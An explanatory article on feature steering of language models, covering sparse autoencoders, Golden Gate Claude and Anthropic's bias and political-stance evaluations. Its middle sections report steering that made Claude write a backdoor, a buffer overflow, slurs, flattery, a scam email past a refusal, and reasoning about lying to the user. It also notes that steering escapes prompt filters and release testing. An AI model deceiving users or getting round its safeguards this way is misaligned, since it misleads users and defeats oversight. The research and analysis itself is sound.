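# Feature steering of language models and its dual use

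## How features are found and turned up or down

Feature steering changes what a language model writes by turning an internal representation of a concept up or down while the model runs. Software alters some of the numbers the model computes to produce its next word, without changing the model's parameters or the user's prompt. In the best-known demonstration, in May 2024, researchers at Anthropic, which develops the Claude models, amplified a representation of the Golden Gate Bridge, and the model began to describe itself as the bridge. The same operation can make a model more or less likely to refuse dangerous requests, flatter its user or repeat a prejudice. The technique is therefore dual-use, a term from export control for things that serve both benign and harmful ends.

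### Tokens, layers and activations

A language model splits its input into tokens, which are words or pieces of words, and turns each token into a long list of numbers. Each list then passes through a stack of layers. In a transformer, the design behind nearly all current language models, each layer computes something from the list and adds the result back to it. Part of that computation brings in information from earlier tokens, and part works on each token alone. After the last layer, the model converts the list for the final token into a probability for every possible next token, selects one, appends it to the text and repeats the process.

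The running list of numbers that the model keeps for each token is called the residual stream, and its value at one layer for one token is an activation. Qwen3-8B, a mid-sized model from Alibaba, has 36 layers and an activation of 4,096 numbers at each, so a passage of a hundred tokens produces almost fifteen million numbers. Steering works because each layer adds to the stream rather than overwriting it. If someone adds another list of numbers at a middle layer, the later layers process it as if an earlier layer had added it.

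### Why a concept might be a direction

A list of 4,096 numbers is a point in a space with 4,096 dimensions, and adding another list to it moves the point some distance in some direction. The linear representation hypothesis holds that models encode concepts as directions in this space, so the further an activation lies along the direction for "French", the more strongly the model represents French at that token.

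The way transformers work gives some reason to expect features to be directions. Most of their operations are multiplications and additions, which distort directions little, and the layers repeatedly rescale activations, which changes a point's distance from the origin but largely preserves its direction. *Understanding Unreliability of Steering Vectors in Language Models* (2026) presents both arguments but concludes that the strong form of the linear representation hypothesis, that every feature is a clean linear direction, is "almost certainly false". The weak form, that some features are directions, has much better support. *A Survey on the Linear Representation Hypothesis* (2026) collects the evidence on each side. Among the counterexamples are the days of the week, which transformers arrange in a circle. The survey also warns that evidence for one linear feature does not carry over to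 the next. Anyone who steers a model is therefore assuming, for each concept, that a straight line is a good enough approximation over the distance they intend to push the activations.

A second hypothesis, the superposition hypothesis, holds that models store far more features than they have dimensions by using directions that are not quite perpendicular. A space of 4,096 dimensions has room for only 4,096 directions at exact right angles to one another, but for enormously more if the angles can be slightly off. *How Many Features Can a Language Model Store* (2026) supports the idea mathematically, showing that the number of features can grow exponentially with the number of neurons even if later layers can read features only by linear operations. Because these directions overlap slightly, a push along one also moves the activation slightly along others, which is one possible source of side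 effects.

### The sparse autoencoder

If features outnumber dimensions, nobody can find them by looking at the numbers in an activation one at a time. Looking at single neurons is not much better. *Scaling Monosemanticity* (Templeton, Conerly and colleagues, 2024) compared a random subset of the features found in Claude 3 Sonnet with every neuron in the preceding layers. For 82% of these features, no neuron had a correlation above 0.3. The neurons inspected by hand typically responded to several unrelated things.

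Their tool for finding features was a sparse autoencoder (SAE), a small network trained to rewrite each activation as a sum of a few features drawn from a very large set. It has two layers. The first, the encoder, takes an activation x and computes one number for each feature i, which states how active that feature is:

fᵢ(x) = ReLU(eᵢ · x + bᵢ)

Here eᵢ is a list of learned weights, bᵢ is a learned offset, and ReLU replaces any negative result with zero. A feature is thus either off or on to some positive degree. The second layer, the decoder, holds a direction dᵢ for every feature and rebuilds the activation by adding these directions up, each in proportion to its feature's activity:

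x̂ = b + Σᵢ fᵢ(x) dᵢ

The reconstruction x̂ should resemble x, and it should use few features. Training pursues both aims at once by minimising the average, over many activations, of

‖x − x̂‖² + λ Σᵢ fᵢ(x) ‖dᵢ‖

The first term is the squared distance between the activation and its reconstruction. The second penalizes every active feature, and the constant λ sets how large the penalty is. The penalty includes the length ‖dᵢ‖ because otherwise training could shrink it by making every fᵢ tiny and every dᵢ long, without using fewer features. After training, researchers scale each dᵢ to length one and call it the feature's direction. Researchers don't specify in advance which concepts the network should find. When features do correspond to concepts, it is because a description in terms of recurring concepts needs few active features.

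Templeton and colleagues trained three such networks on the residual stream at the middle layer of Claude 3 Sonnet, with about 1 million, 4 million and 34 million features. In all three, fewer than 300 features were active on an average token, and the reconstruction explained at least 65% of the variance of the activations, so the features missed up to about a third of it. Over a sample of ten million tokens, roughly 2% of the features in the smallest network never fired, compared with 35% in the middle one and 65% in the largest, so fewer than 12 million of the largest network's 34 million features fired at all. Even so, Templeton and colleagues thought it quite likely that they had found orders of magnitude fewer features than the model contains.

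Features initially have numbers but no names. To name one, researchers look for what the texts on which it fires most strongly have in common, or have another language model write the description. Templeton and colleagues checked four of their labels by having a second model, Claude 3 Opus, score how well the text matched the label for about a thousand activations of each feature. The match was very good where the features fired strongly but looser where they fired weakly. For example, the bridge feature also fired weakly on other San Francisco landmarks. The researchers found it harder to measure whether a feature fires every time its concept appears. A label is a claim about what activates a feature, so researchers have to steer with the feature to find out how it affects the output.

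### Adding and clamping

The simplest way to steer is to add a multiple of the direction to the activation as it passes:

x′ = x + αd

The number α is the steering strength. A positive α turns the concept up and a negative one turns it down. The other way to steer is clamping, which fixes the feature's activation at a chosen value whatever the input.

A toy model with three dimensions shows the difference. Let the activation be x = (2, 1, 0) and the concept's direction be d = (0, 0.6, 0.8), which has length one. Multiplying the two lists entry by entry and summing gives the component of x along d, which is 0.6, so the concept is faintly present. Adding 5d, or (0, 3, 4), to x gives (2, 4, 4) and raises the component to 5.6. Fixing the component at 5 instead requires adding only 4.4d to x, which gives (2, 3.64, 3.52). Subtracting 5d from x gives (2, −2, −4), where the component is −4.4.

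In a second activation, (2, 1, 3), the concept is already strong, with a component of 3. Adding 5d raises that component to 8, while clamping it at 5 adds only 2d. Addition changes the component by the same amount at every token, whereas clamping changes it by however much is needed to reach the chosen value.

The toy example measures the concept by projecting x onto d, but a real SAE computes the feature's value with an encoder that has its own weights and offset. The encoder might well output zero for a component as small as 0.6, and clamping at 5 would then add the full 5d, giving (2, 4, 4), the same result as plain addition. With fewer than 300 features active out of millions, most features are off at most tokens, so clamping a feature usually amounts to adding its direction.

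Templeton and colleagues implemented clamping by splitting each activation into the SAE's reconstruction and the leftover error. They changed one feature in the reconstruction, added the error back unchanged to preserve what the SAE had failed to capture, and ran the later layers on the result. They did this at every token of every input. They could also clamp a feature to a negative value, which the encoder never produces, to subtract the feature's direction from the activation.

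The steering strength had to be tuned for each feature. Interesting effects usually required values outside the range that the feature reached on ordinary text. The researchers suspected this was because related features normally fire together and they were moving only one. At extreme values, such as a hundred times the observed maximum, the model tended to break down and could repeat a single token indefinitely. Morise (2026), in *Information-Theoretic Design of Sparse Autoencoder-Based Steering*, found the same trade-off on a harmless task, steering a model towards one of seven kinds of discussion question. As the strength rose, more of the output was of the intended kind, until fluency began to fall, which happened early for some kinds of question.

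### Directions without an autoencoder

Training an SAE takes a lot of compute, and one can find a direction without it. A contrastive vector is the difference between a model's activations on two contrasting sets of texts. To find a direction for politeness, one collects polite and rude replies, runs the model on both, averages the activations in each group and subtracts the rude average from the polite one. *Creating Steering Vectors via Input Optimisation* (2026) describes the main variants. Activation Addition uses a single pair of prompts, and Contrastive Activation Addition uses many. Representation engineering also starts from many pairs but takes the principal direction along which their differences vary. To steer with any of these directions, one adds αd to the model's activations, as with an SAE direction.

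A contrastive vector requires its maker to name the behaviour in advance, whereas an SAE produces a catalogue that may contain concepts nobody thought to look for. A contrastive vector also picks up any other differences between the two sets of texts. *Where Steering Signals Come From* (Ye, Ran and colleagues, 2026) measured how much the choice of text matters by keeping the steering procedure fixed on three open models and varying only where the activations were taken from. Steering succeeded in about 48% of cases on average when the activations came from the end of an instruction, just before the model would answer, and in about 20% when they were averaged over answers that already displayed the behaviour.

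Researchers have not settled which kind of direction steers better. Templeton and colleagues took seven features that steered Claude 3 Sonnet well and tried to reproduce each effect with a contrastive vector built from one or two examples. Two of the vectors worked about as well as the features, and five did not work. The comparison favours the features, because they were already known to steer well and the vectors were built from very little data. Templeton and colleagues expected that contrastive methods might do as well or better with more examples. A later paper, *Creating Steering Vectors via Input Optimisation*, finds no clear advantage for SAEs in comparable settings. Morise also notes that the features people find easiest to interpret are not necessarily the ones that steer best.

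In practice, researchers mix the two approaches. To find the right SAE feature among tens of thousands, they commonly run contrasting texts through the encoder and see which features' activations differ most. Deng, Wang and colleagues (2026) describe this method in *Qwen-Scope*, their release of SAEs for Alibaba's Qwen models. In one example, a model switched to Chinese halfway through answering an English question. The team ranked the features by how strongly each fired on the faulty answer and found one for Chinese text near the top. When they suppressed it, the answer stayed in English.

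### The same dial in both directions

The arithmetic of x + αd is the same whether d stands for a bridge, a literary style or a refusal, and whether α is positive or negative. A researcher who isolates the direction for a safeguard in order to strengthen it has therefore also found how to weaken it.

Turning a harmless feature up or down can have opposite effects. Claude 3 Sonnet has a feature that fires on errors in computer code. When Templeton and colleagues turned it up on a correct program, the model produced an error message for a fault that did not exist. When they turned it down on a program with a misspelt variable, the model gave the output that the program would have produced without the mistake. Deng and colleagues tested features for repetition in a Qwen model. Amplifying them on normal responses induced loops of repeated text, and suppressing them on responses prone to looping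 reduced the loops. However, the features also fired when a user had asked the model to repeat something, so the team decided against training the model to suppress them.

Subtracting a feature's direction does not necessarily have the opposite effect of adding it. The encoder never outputs a value below zero, so a negative amount has no obvious meaning for most concepts, and subtracting a direction from an activation that never contained it may do nothing useful. There is also some evidence that steering degrades a model's output more easily than it improves it. Deng and colleagues first tried to use steering to generate better answers for further training, but gave up because steering alone could not produce correct multi-step reasoning and tended to make the text less fluent. They then used it to generate bad answers instead, writing that "undesirable behaviors are easier to induce than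 correct ones". They give no figures for the abandoned attempt, and their evidence concerns reasoning tasks rather than safeguards, but it gives some reason to question proposals that treat a steering control as neutral.

The researchers also steered a model into endless repetition and used the results in training as examples of what to avoid. The model then repeated itself far less often, so turning up an undesirable feature was helpful in this case. Knowing which concept was steered, and whether it was turned up or down, is therefore not enough to tell use from misuse. That also requires knowing the purpose of the steering and what happens to the output.

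### Who has the access to steer

Steering requires the ability to change activations in a running model. The developer can do this, but a customer of an ordinary chat service can only send and receive text. Claude 3 Sonnet, for example, was a proprietary model, and Anthropic's own staff were the first to steer it.

Anyone can download and run an open-weight model, which gives them control of all its parameters and lets them build a contrastive vector from a handful of texts. Good SAEs used to be harder to get. Lieberum, Rajamanoharan and colleagues (2024) observed in *Gemma Scope* that the cost of training a comprehensive set limited research outside industry. Google DeepMind, where they worked, released a free set for its Gemma 2 models, with a tutorial and an interactive demonstration on the website Neuronpedia. *Discovering Millions of Interpretable Features with Sparse Autoencoders* (2026)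 compared public sets for Llama 3.1, Gemma 2, Gemma 3, Qwen3 and Qwen3.5, and added its own for the instruction-following versions of Qwen3, which are closer to what people deploy.

These releases are meant for research, but their makers know they can be used for other purposes. Deng and colleagues acknowledge that interpretability research does not yet offer sufficient safeguards against misuse. Their terms forbid using the tools to interfere with a model's capabilities outside scientific research, under penalty of losing the licence. This may deter a company with a legal department, but it does not technically prevent a person with a copy of the files from breaking the terms.

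The remaining route is a steering interface, which is a product, API or web page that lets people steer a model without building the tools themselves. The developer or a third party can provide one. An interface to an open-weight model mostly saves effort, since a determined user could have done the work alone, while an interface to a closed model gives outsiders access they didn't have before. Unlike with a public release, the provider keeps control over which features to offer, how far users can turn them up or down, and when to shut the service down.

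### Steering beside prompting and fine-tuning

Two more familiar ways to change a model's behaviour are prompting, which changes the input, and fine-tuning, which changes the parameters through further training. Fine-tuning is expensive and typically needs a lot of human-labelled data, as *Steer Like the LLM* (2026) points out, and its effects last until someone replaces the model. Steering leaves the parameters unchanged, and an operator can switch it on or off between requests. It also gives finer control over the intervention itself than prompting does. *One Token Can Be Enough* (2026) lists the direction, strength, layer and token position as settings the person steering can explicitly choose.

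Steering can be adjusted more finely than prompting, but this has not given better control of behaviour. *How Controllable Are Large Language Models?* (2026) tested both methods on personality, sentiment and features of language, at three levels of detail. Prompting did better overall. Steering could match or beat it at the coarsest level, where the target was a broad tendency, but fell well behind as the target became more specific. But on Morise's discussion questions, steering Gemma 2 beat a plain instruction for five of the seven kinds. Still, a developer who only wants a politer assistant will often get better results by prompting the model to be polite.

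The coarse result is the relevant one for safety because a model's readiness to refuse or flatter is a broad tendency, and because steering acts at a point that some common protections do not cover. Prompts can be filtered and logged, and a model trained to refuse can decline the requests in them. A steering vector leaves no trace in the conversation, and it acts on the same activations that would produce a refusal. Screening prompts and testing the model as shipped therefore does not check the vector or the model's behaviour under it.

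## Golden Gate Claude and the harmful features found beside it

On 21 May 2024, Templeton and colleagues published features they had found in Claude 3 Sonnet, the model Anthropic's customers were then using. Earlier steering experiments had mostly used much smaller models. One feature in the largest of the three autoencoders fired most strongly on references to the Golden Gate Bridge. It had the highest average activation of any feature on the first sentence of Wikipedia's article about the bridge in every language the team tried, including Japanese and Greek. It also fired on photographs of the bridge, although the autoencoder was trained only on text.

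The researchers clamped this feature to ten times its highest recorded value on ordinary text. When asked about its physical form, Claude usually answered that it had none because it was an AI model. With the feature clamped, the reply that Anthropic published began "I am the Golden Gate Bridge" and described the bridge as the model's physical form. Clamping a broader feature for transport infrastructure, which fires on trains, ferries and tunnels, to five times its maximum had a milder effect, making the model mention a bridge in a reply that otherwise would not have included one.

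The team tested its labels by turning the features up in conversations where they were inactive. The output changed to match the labels, which was not guaranteed. This is good evidence that the model uses the bridge direction when it writes about the bridge, and that the feature does more than correlate with the topic in the input.

### Twenty-four hours in public

Later the same week, Anthropic put the steered model on its public website for 24 hours. Visitors could talk to it by clicking a small bridge icon, but they could not choose which feature was steered or how strongly.

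Anthropic's announcement described some typical replies. When a user asked how to spend ten dollars, the model recommended driving across the bridge and paying the toll. Its love story was about a car that longed to cross the bridge on a foggy day. Willison (2024) recorded stranger replies in *Golden Gate Claude*, a post on his software blog. The model's first suggestion for naming a pet pelican was "Golden Gate", because of the bird's orange colour and "beautiful suspension cables". Its recipe for chocolate-covered pretzels told the cook to wipe away any fog and pour the chocolate over the bridge, which would remain open to pedestrians. Willison also copied out a notice warning visitors not to expect "reasonable" responses.

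Another user saved a conversation in which the model denied being obsessed with the bridge but wrote in the same reply that it imagined seeing the bridge. At least in that exchange, asking the model about its condition would not have revealed the steering.

Anthropic distinguished the demonstration from prompting Claude to pretend to be a bridge and from fine-tuning it on extra data, calling it "a precise, surgical change" to the model's internal activations. The intervention was precise in that it altered one feature out of millions, but its effects were broad. Claude brought up the bridge in recipes and pet names as readily as in answers to questions about San Francisco, and its pretzel recipe was no longer very useful.

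### Errors that look like ordinary answers

Something was obviously wrong with Golden Gate Claude. Other experiments in the same paper changed how the model reasoned about code, and those effects were harder to spot.

The code-error feature made the model invent errors when turned up and overlook them when turned down. It fired on a misspelt variable in Python and on the same mistake in two other programming languages, but not on the same misspelling in an English sentence about directions. It also fired on division by zero and on invalid inputs to a function. Templeton and colleagues concluded that it represents many kinds of programming error, though they suspected that other features represent errors too. When they set the feature to three times its maximum, the model invented an error message that included a file location and the name of a real person, which they removed before publication.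 When they set it to minus five times its maximum and added a symbol marking a new line of code, the model rewrote the faulty function with the spelling fixed. They cautioned that this last effect depended on details of the prompt.

A second feature fired on functions that add numbers, including those that only called another function to do the addition. The team clamped it to five times its maximum and asked the model for the output of a short program that multiplied 1 by 2. The model answered 2 without steering, but with steering it answered 3 and described the function as returning the sum of its two inputs.

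The explanation matched the wrong answer, so a user would have had to read the program to notice the mistake. Someone who relied on a model to check code could be misled in the same way if steering made it overlook a real bug.

Steering could also change how the model described itself. The team turned down a feature that fires on dialogue and on assistants in general, then asked the model who it was. The model, which normally introduced itself as an artificial intelligence created by Anthropic, answered that it was a person who was there to help.

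### What happened when the team turned up harmful features

The researchers also went looking for features connected with harm, and steered with some of them to see whether the output changed accordingly.

Two of the features concerned code that is dangerous rather than merely faulty. The first fired on security vulnerabilities. Turning it up made the model write a short program that copied text into a block of memory one byte too small to hold it. This mistake is called a buffer overflow, and attackers can sometimes exploit it. The unsteered model wrote the same program correctly. The second feature fired on discussions of backdoors, which are hidden ways into a system, and on images of hidden cameras and of jewellery with a USB drive inside. Steering with it made the model write a backdoor. The model added helpful comments and used the word "backdoor" in a variable name, so the code's purpose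 was hardly concealed.

For bias, the paper's main example was a feature that fires on discussions of gender imbalance in professions, which Templeton and colleagues labeled "gender bias awareness". The team had the model complete a sentence about asking a nurse a question. The unsteered model offered several completions, some with "she" and some with "he". With the feature turned up, it used only feminine pronouns, then explained that nursing had historically been a female-dominated profession and that such completions showed the influence of gender stereotypes. This reply fits the label well, since the model both produced the stereotype and commented on it. The example shows that the feature affects how the model writes about gender, but it is less clear that it makes the model more prejudiced.

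A feature for hatred and slurs had a much less ambiguous effect. When the team strengthened it enough, the model alternated between racist abuse and attacks on itself for having written it, at one point calling its own output hate speech from "a deplorable bot". The researchers found this unnerving, partly because the self-criticism suggested "an internal conflict of sorts". They stressed that the model would not necessarily write such things in normal operation, and compared the experiment to forcing it to do something its training had taught it to resist. The self-criticism is a sign that steering had not erased that training, although it came only after the model had written the abuse.

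In the flattery example, a user claimed to have invented the saying "Stop and smell the roses". By default, the model replied that the phrase was an idiom in use since at least the 1800s. With a feature for sycophantic praise turned up, it accepted the claim, predicted that the saying would be remembered as one of the greatest in history and called the user "an unmatched genius". The steering therefore made the reply less accurate as well as more flattering.

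Several features were related to deception and the pursuit of power. They fired on texts about biding one's time, manipulating people, or revealing one's true aims after gaining the upper hand. In the published steering example from this group, the researchers turned up a feature for secrecy and gave the model space to write out its reasoning before answering. In that space, the model wrote that it would lie to the user and keep a secret.

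The team also tried steering the model to be more honest. They asked it to forget a word, which this kind of model cannot do while the word remains in the conversation. By default, the model claimed it had forgotten. When the team turned up a feature for openness and honesty, the model gave an accurate answer instead. Turning up a feature for internal conflicts and dilemmas had a similar effect: the model repeated the word and explained that it could not forget things. The team had not expected this second feature to matter until they noticed that it was active just before the false reply.

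The example most relevant to safeguards was a feature that activated on scam emails. Anthropic presumed that it normally helps the model recognise such emails and warn people against answering them. Turning the feature up made the model write a scam email. If the presumption is right, the same feature supports a protective behaviour at ordinary values and a harmful one at artificially high values, and removing it would weaken the protection.

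Anthropic described this result as overcoming Claude's harmlessness training, which is meant to stop it from helping with harmful requests. The published example supports a narrower claim. The user asked for an email requesting money from someone and did not mention a scam. Such a request can be innocent, as when people ask their parents for money. The unsteered model refused, saying the request could be fraudulent. The steered model wrote an appeal for someone to send a million dollars to a bank account immediately, with a promise to repay it with interest. Steering turned a refusal into a scam email, but the refusal was arguably overcautious, and the email would have fooled few people. Templeton and colleagues also found a feature related to biological weapons, but they report no steering experiment with it.

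### The warning against reading too much into the features

Templeton and colleagues warned early in the paper against concluding from this catalogue that Claude 3 Sonnet was secretly deceitful or bigoted. They distinguished between knowing about lies, being capable of lying and actually lying. A large and varied collection of training text includes many stories about betrayal, flattery and murderous robots, so it would be more surprising if the model had no representation of these things. Without one, it could not recognise a scam or discuss racism.

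The activation of such a feature also does not reveal an intention. When Templeton and colleagues asked the model how it was feeling or what was going on in its head, the active features included ones for ghosts, being trapped, and artificial intelligence that escapes human control and threatens humanity. They pointed out that a feature for dangerous AI might activate simply because the model is explaining that its makers trained it to be harmless. They considered it more informative to ask when the features activate, for example during successful attempts to get around a model's safeguards.

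Anthropic wrote in its summary that the praise feature does not mean Claude will be sycophantic, "but merely that it could be". It added that the research had given the model no new capabilities and that users could not steer Claude in this way.

These warnings concern what the model is likely to do when nobody interferes with it. They are less reassuring about what someone can make it do, because the steering experiments show that turning up a single feature can be enough to bring out a latent ability to write scams or abuse. The researchers were equally cautious about the benefits. They said their work did not show that any feature was useful for safety, only that many seemed like they might be.

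### How far the examples go

The evidence consists of individual replies. For each feature, Templeton and colleagues typically show the default and steered outputs for a single prompt. They chose the features and prompts by hand and adjusted the steering strength until they saw an interesting effect. They do not report how many prompts they tried, how many features did nothing when steered, or how often an effect would recur if the request were reworded. Anthropic did not systematically measure the effects of steering on the same model until a later study.

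If steering makes a model write a scam email once, that is enough to show that it can, but not how often the model would comply or whether it could still do anything else competently while steered. A model that writes scam emails fluently is a greater concern than one that does so on one attempt in fifty and produces nonsense on the rest.

It is also possible that steering hard enough in any direction would have disrupted the model's training. The paper's comparison with contrastive vectors is a partial check on this. The vectors for secrecy and flattery were among those that failed even after the researchers had tuned their strength by hand, so it is unlikely that disturbance alone produced the feature results. The comparison doesn't settle the matter, because it was small and informal, and the researchers said they had not rigorously evaluated features against other ways of steering.

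All of the features came from the model's middle layer. The team chose it partly because they expected to find abstract concepts there, and partly because working with the residual stream took less computation than the alternatives. The set of features was incomplete even for that layer. Claude 3 Sonnet could list every London borough when asked, but the largest autoencoder had features for only about 60% of them. Rare concepts were the most likely to be missing. The researchers estimated that finding a dedicated feature for something mentioned once in a billion tokens would take on the order of a billion working features. Failing to find a feature for a dangerous subject is therefore weak evidence that the model knows nothing about it, or that nobody could steer the model towards it by another route.

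### A French tower and a narrow range

Outsiders could not repeat the experiment on Claude because Anthropic did not release the model. An open reproduction, the Eiffel Tower Llama, instead used Llama 3.1 8B Instruct, a fairly small open-weight model from Meta. Its maker took an Eiffel Tower feature from a public autoencoder and tried to produce a similar fixation.

It was hard to find a strength that worked across prompts. When asked "Who are you?", the model claimed to be a large metal structure at a strength of 8 and produced repetitive gibberish at 11. When asked for business ideas, it showed no obvious effect at 8 and clearly mentioned the tower only at 11.

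A more systematic test used 50 prompts over a range of strengths. Another language model graded each answer from 0 to 2 on whether it referred to the tower, whether it followed the user's instruction and how fluent it was. At low strengths, the steered model behaved as usual. As the strength increased, it began to mention the tower, but its grades for following instructions and fluency fell abruptly. At still higher strengths, it stopped mentioning the tower and printed the letter E over and over. The best results came when the added vector was about half as long as a typical activation at that layer, and only a narrow range around that length was usable.

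At the best steering strength, the steered model averaged 1.03 for mentioning the tower and 0.78 for fluency over 400 prompts. An unsteered model told to mention the tower in every response scored 1.55 for fluency. On a combined grade, which is zero if any of its three parts is zero, the steered model scored 0.44 and the instructed model scored 1.67.

Clamping the feature made the model mention the tower more often than adding the vector did, without lowering the other grades. AxBench, an earlier benchmark of steering methods, had found the opposite on Google's Gemma models. Choosing words less randomly and penalising repetition improved fluency. Steering with eight Eiffel Tower features at once, spread over several layers, was only marginally better than using one. Templeton and colleagues had suspected that steering needs such high values because it moves one feature without the related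 ones that normally fire with it, and this result is some evidence against that. But the eight features may have been near duplicates, and the grades were so noisy that the search for the best combination could easily have missed it.

The best strength for Llama was about twice the feature's highest recorded value, and strengths above roughly four times the maximum almost always produced gibberish. Claude stayed coherent at ten times. Claude 3 Sonnet's larger size might explain the difference, or Anthropic may have picked a feature that happened to steer unusually well. The multiples are also not directly comparable, because a feature's recorded maximum depends on the autoencoder and the text used to measure it. A strength that works for one model, feature and prompt is therefore a poor guide to what will work for another. If a harmful feature has no effect or produces gibberish at one strength,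 that doesn't show it is harmless, because a different strength might work.

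## Steering bias and political stance in Claude 3 Sonnet

Five months after publishing the features it had found in Claude 3 Sonnet, Anthropic tested whether steering with some of them could reduce social biases without damaging the model in other ways. *Evaluating feature steering* (2024) reports how the model's answers on standard tests changed. Some features reduced bias, but others changed answers on subjects that had little to do with their labels.

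### Twenty-nine features and five tests

The researchers chose 29 features from the largest autoencoder. Most concerned social bias or politics, such as ageism, gender roles, racism, left-wing ideologies and opposition to abortion. Several represented neutrality or balanced views, and a few were largely unrelated, including one for Asian food. They steered with one feature at a time, at nine strengths between −20 and 20, a range they described as arbitrary.

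To check whether the model still worked, the team used MMLU, which has multiple-choice exam questions on dozens of subjects, and PubMedQA, which has questions about biomedical research. A third test, BBQ (Bias Benchmark for QA), measures nine kinds of social bias, including those about age, disability, religion and race. Its questions describe a situation involving people from different social groups and ask which of them did something, often without giving enough information to tell. A model that picks the person who fits a stereotype gets a higher bias score. The last two tests were multiple-choice questions about abortion and immigration, and the team counted how often the model chose the anti-abortion or anti-immigration answer.

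The team estimated the model's preferences from ten sampled answers to each question. This small sample makes the estimates noisy, and the results fluctuate visibly even at steering strengths near zero, so minor differences between features mean little.

### The range in which the model kept its knowledge

Steering between −5 and 5 had little effect on accuracy on MMLU or PubMedQA. Beyond that range, accuracy fell sharply, in some cases until the model was unusable. To the team's surprise, the same range held for all 29 features.

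In the earlier nurse example, the model still completed the sentence as asked with the "gender bias awareness" feature at a strength of 5. At 12, outside that range, it greeted the user and talked about how few men teach in elementary schools (Durmus et al., 2024, *Appendix to "Evaluating Feature Steering"*).

The range from −5 to 5, which Anthropic called a "sweet spot", is safe only in the sense that the model kept its general knowledge. All the changes in bias and political stance that the team later reported occurred within this range, so a developer who tested a steered model only with exam questions would have missed them.

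Common checks for broken text can also miss damage. In *Steering grids for sparse-autoencoder features*, Riegler and Torpmann-Hagen (2026) steered small open-weight models and found that detectors for repeated loops and abnormal lengths flagged no degenerate output at some settings where vocabulary variety had fallen to a third of its normal level. The range of settings judged safe therefore depends on which kinds of damage researchers measure.

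### Features that lowered bias and one that raised it

The most encouraging result came from a feature for multiple perspectives and balance. Turning it up to 5 lowered the overall BBQ bias score by about 3% compared with no steering. Age bias fell by 17% and disability bias by 7%, while accuracy held steady. A feature for neutrality and impartiality also tended to lower bias in all nine categories, but accuracy fell slightly. One possible reason is that some BBQ questions contain enough information to answer them, and a model that avoids choosing between people whenever social groups come up will get those questions wrong even though it looks unbiased.

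Raising the strength of the "gender bias awareness" feature from −5 to 5 increased gender bias by 10%. It also increased age bias by 13%, even though the feature does not necessarily fire on text about age. A developer who relied on the label might well have turned the feature up to make a hiring assistant fairer, which would have increased its bias by this measure.

Anthropic suggested that the steered model may have overemphasized gender in its answers, which the test then counted as bias. The feature's label was also ambiguous, since it gave only the subject of the texts that activate the feature, and a text about discrimination can condemn it, practise it or report it.

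### An anti-abortion feature that changed answers on immigration

Steering had its largest effects on political questions. Raising the feature for anti-abortion views from −5 to 5 increased anti-abortion answers by 50%, and raising the feature for left-wing ideologies decreased them by 47%. These figures appear to be percentage points, since the team called a drop from 25% to nearly zero on the immigration questions a 25% decrease.

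Steering also had an off-target effect on the immigration questions. The anti-abortion feature increased anti-immigration answers by 21.6%, although it did not appear to fire on text about immigration. The feature chosen for its connection with immigration changed those answers by only 3.9%.

The two features are not quite comparable. Durmus and colleagues describe the immigration feature as firing on the idea of immigrants or foreigners taking jobs from native workers, a claim that people discuss from both sides, whereas the anti-abortion feature represents a position. This difference explains why the immigration feature had so little effect, but it doesn't explain the larger puzzle of why a feature for opposition to abortion affected answers about immigration at all.

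Anthropic thought the concepts might be correlated. In American politics, people who oppose abortion are more likely to favour restricting immigration, and a model trained on their writing would learn that the two views go together. Steering it towards one view might then make it write more like a conservative in general. If so, a better autoencoder would not necessarily remove the effect, because it comes from what the model has learned about people. The team hoped that larger autoencoders would produce fewer off-target effects, but did not test this.

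Whether the neutrality features reduce bias depends on how neutrality is defined. Turning up one for political neutrality increased anti-abortion answers from 32% to 50%, which the team interpreted as neutrality on the issue. It also increased anti-immigration answers by 24%, slightly more than the anti-abortion feature did. People who define neutrality as an even split will see the change on abortion as removing a bias, while those who think the original answers were better supported will see it as introducing one. *Bias Beyond Borders* (2026), which uses steering to reduce political bias in several languages, also relies on a definition of neutrality. It counts movement towards zero on the Political Compass Test, a questionnaire that places people on an economic and a social scale, as a reduction in bias.

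### Why a label is a poor guide to steering

Anthropic concluded that there is "no inherent reason" why the contexts in which a feature activates should correspond to its effect on the output. This is partly because training a sparse autoencoder does not reward directions for having a predictable effect when someone adds them back at an unusual strength. Neither the training nor the labelling uses the model's later layers, which determine the effect of steering.

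Later work found the same gap in other models. Riegler and Torpmann-Hagen examined a feature in a small Qwen model that fired on statements such as an AI's denial that it has feelings. Without steering, 87.5% of the model's answers to questions about its identity contained such a disclaimer. At a high steering strength the disclaimers disappeared, although turning the feature up should have produced more of them. At a moderate strength the model wrote like a contemplative philosopher, though only a minority of those answers were fully coherent. Steering a similar feature in a Gemma model could replace the disclaimers with a collective "we", in text that passed every coherence check. Testing at a single strength would have shown only part of what either feature could do.

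Testing features one at a time can also miss damage that appears only when several are suppressed together. When the same researchers suppressed any one of three features connected with philosophy, disclaimers and wonder, the Qwen model's recipes and instructions for changing a tyre remained intact. When they suppressed all three, the model wrote sentences with placeholders instead of ingredients and tools. Random changes that distorted the activations by the same amount rarely did this, so the damage came from the particular combination of features.

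### Telling the model what to think

A developer can also change a model's political answers with instructions. Durmus and colleagues wrote five prompts on abortion and five on immigration, each telling Claude 3 Sonnet to hold a particular view, then asked it both sets of questions.

| View given in the prompt | Anti-abortion answers | Anti-immigration answers |
|---|---|---|
| Strongly for abortion rights | 13.05% | 40.85% |
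| Generally for abortion rights | 12.8% | 16.3% |
| Mixed feelings about abortion | 46.5% | 34.2% |
| Generally against abortion | 83.0% | 51.45% |
| Strongly against abortion | 68.05% | 48.45% |
| Strongly for immigration | 38.7% | 6.4% |
| Generally for immigration | 29.6% | 4.3% |
| Balanced view of immigration | 50.65% | 24.2% |
| Cautious about immigration | 51.85% | 51.9% |
| Strongly against immigration | 51.0% | 55.2% |

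The prompts had off-target effects too. When prompted to be generally against abortion, the model gave anti-immigration answers about three times as often as when prompted to be generally for abortion rights. This supports the idea that the model associates the two positions, because the connection appears even without feature steering.

Anthropic described feature steering and prompting as comparable in strength and selectivity, but cautioned that the experiments were limited. Prompting produced larger changes. The abortion prompts varied the share of anti-abortion answers by about 70 percentage points, compared with 50 for the most effective feature within the safe range. The immigration prompts varied the share of anti-immigration answers by about 51 points, compared with roughly 25 for the most effective feature. Prompting was not always predictable either, as the prompt strongly opposing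 abortion produced fewer anti-abortion answers than the milder one.

Newer models still respond to this kind of instruction. *Political Ideology Shifts in Large Language Models* (2025) found that every model tested gave more right-wing, authoritarian answers when assigned a persona with those views, and an exploratory comparison with GPT-5.1 showed a similar pattern.

### Tilting answers without telling users

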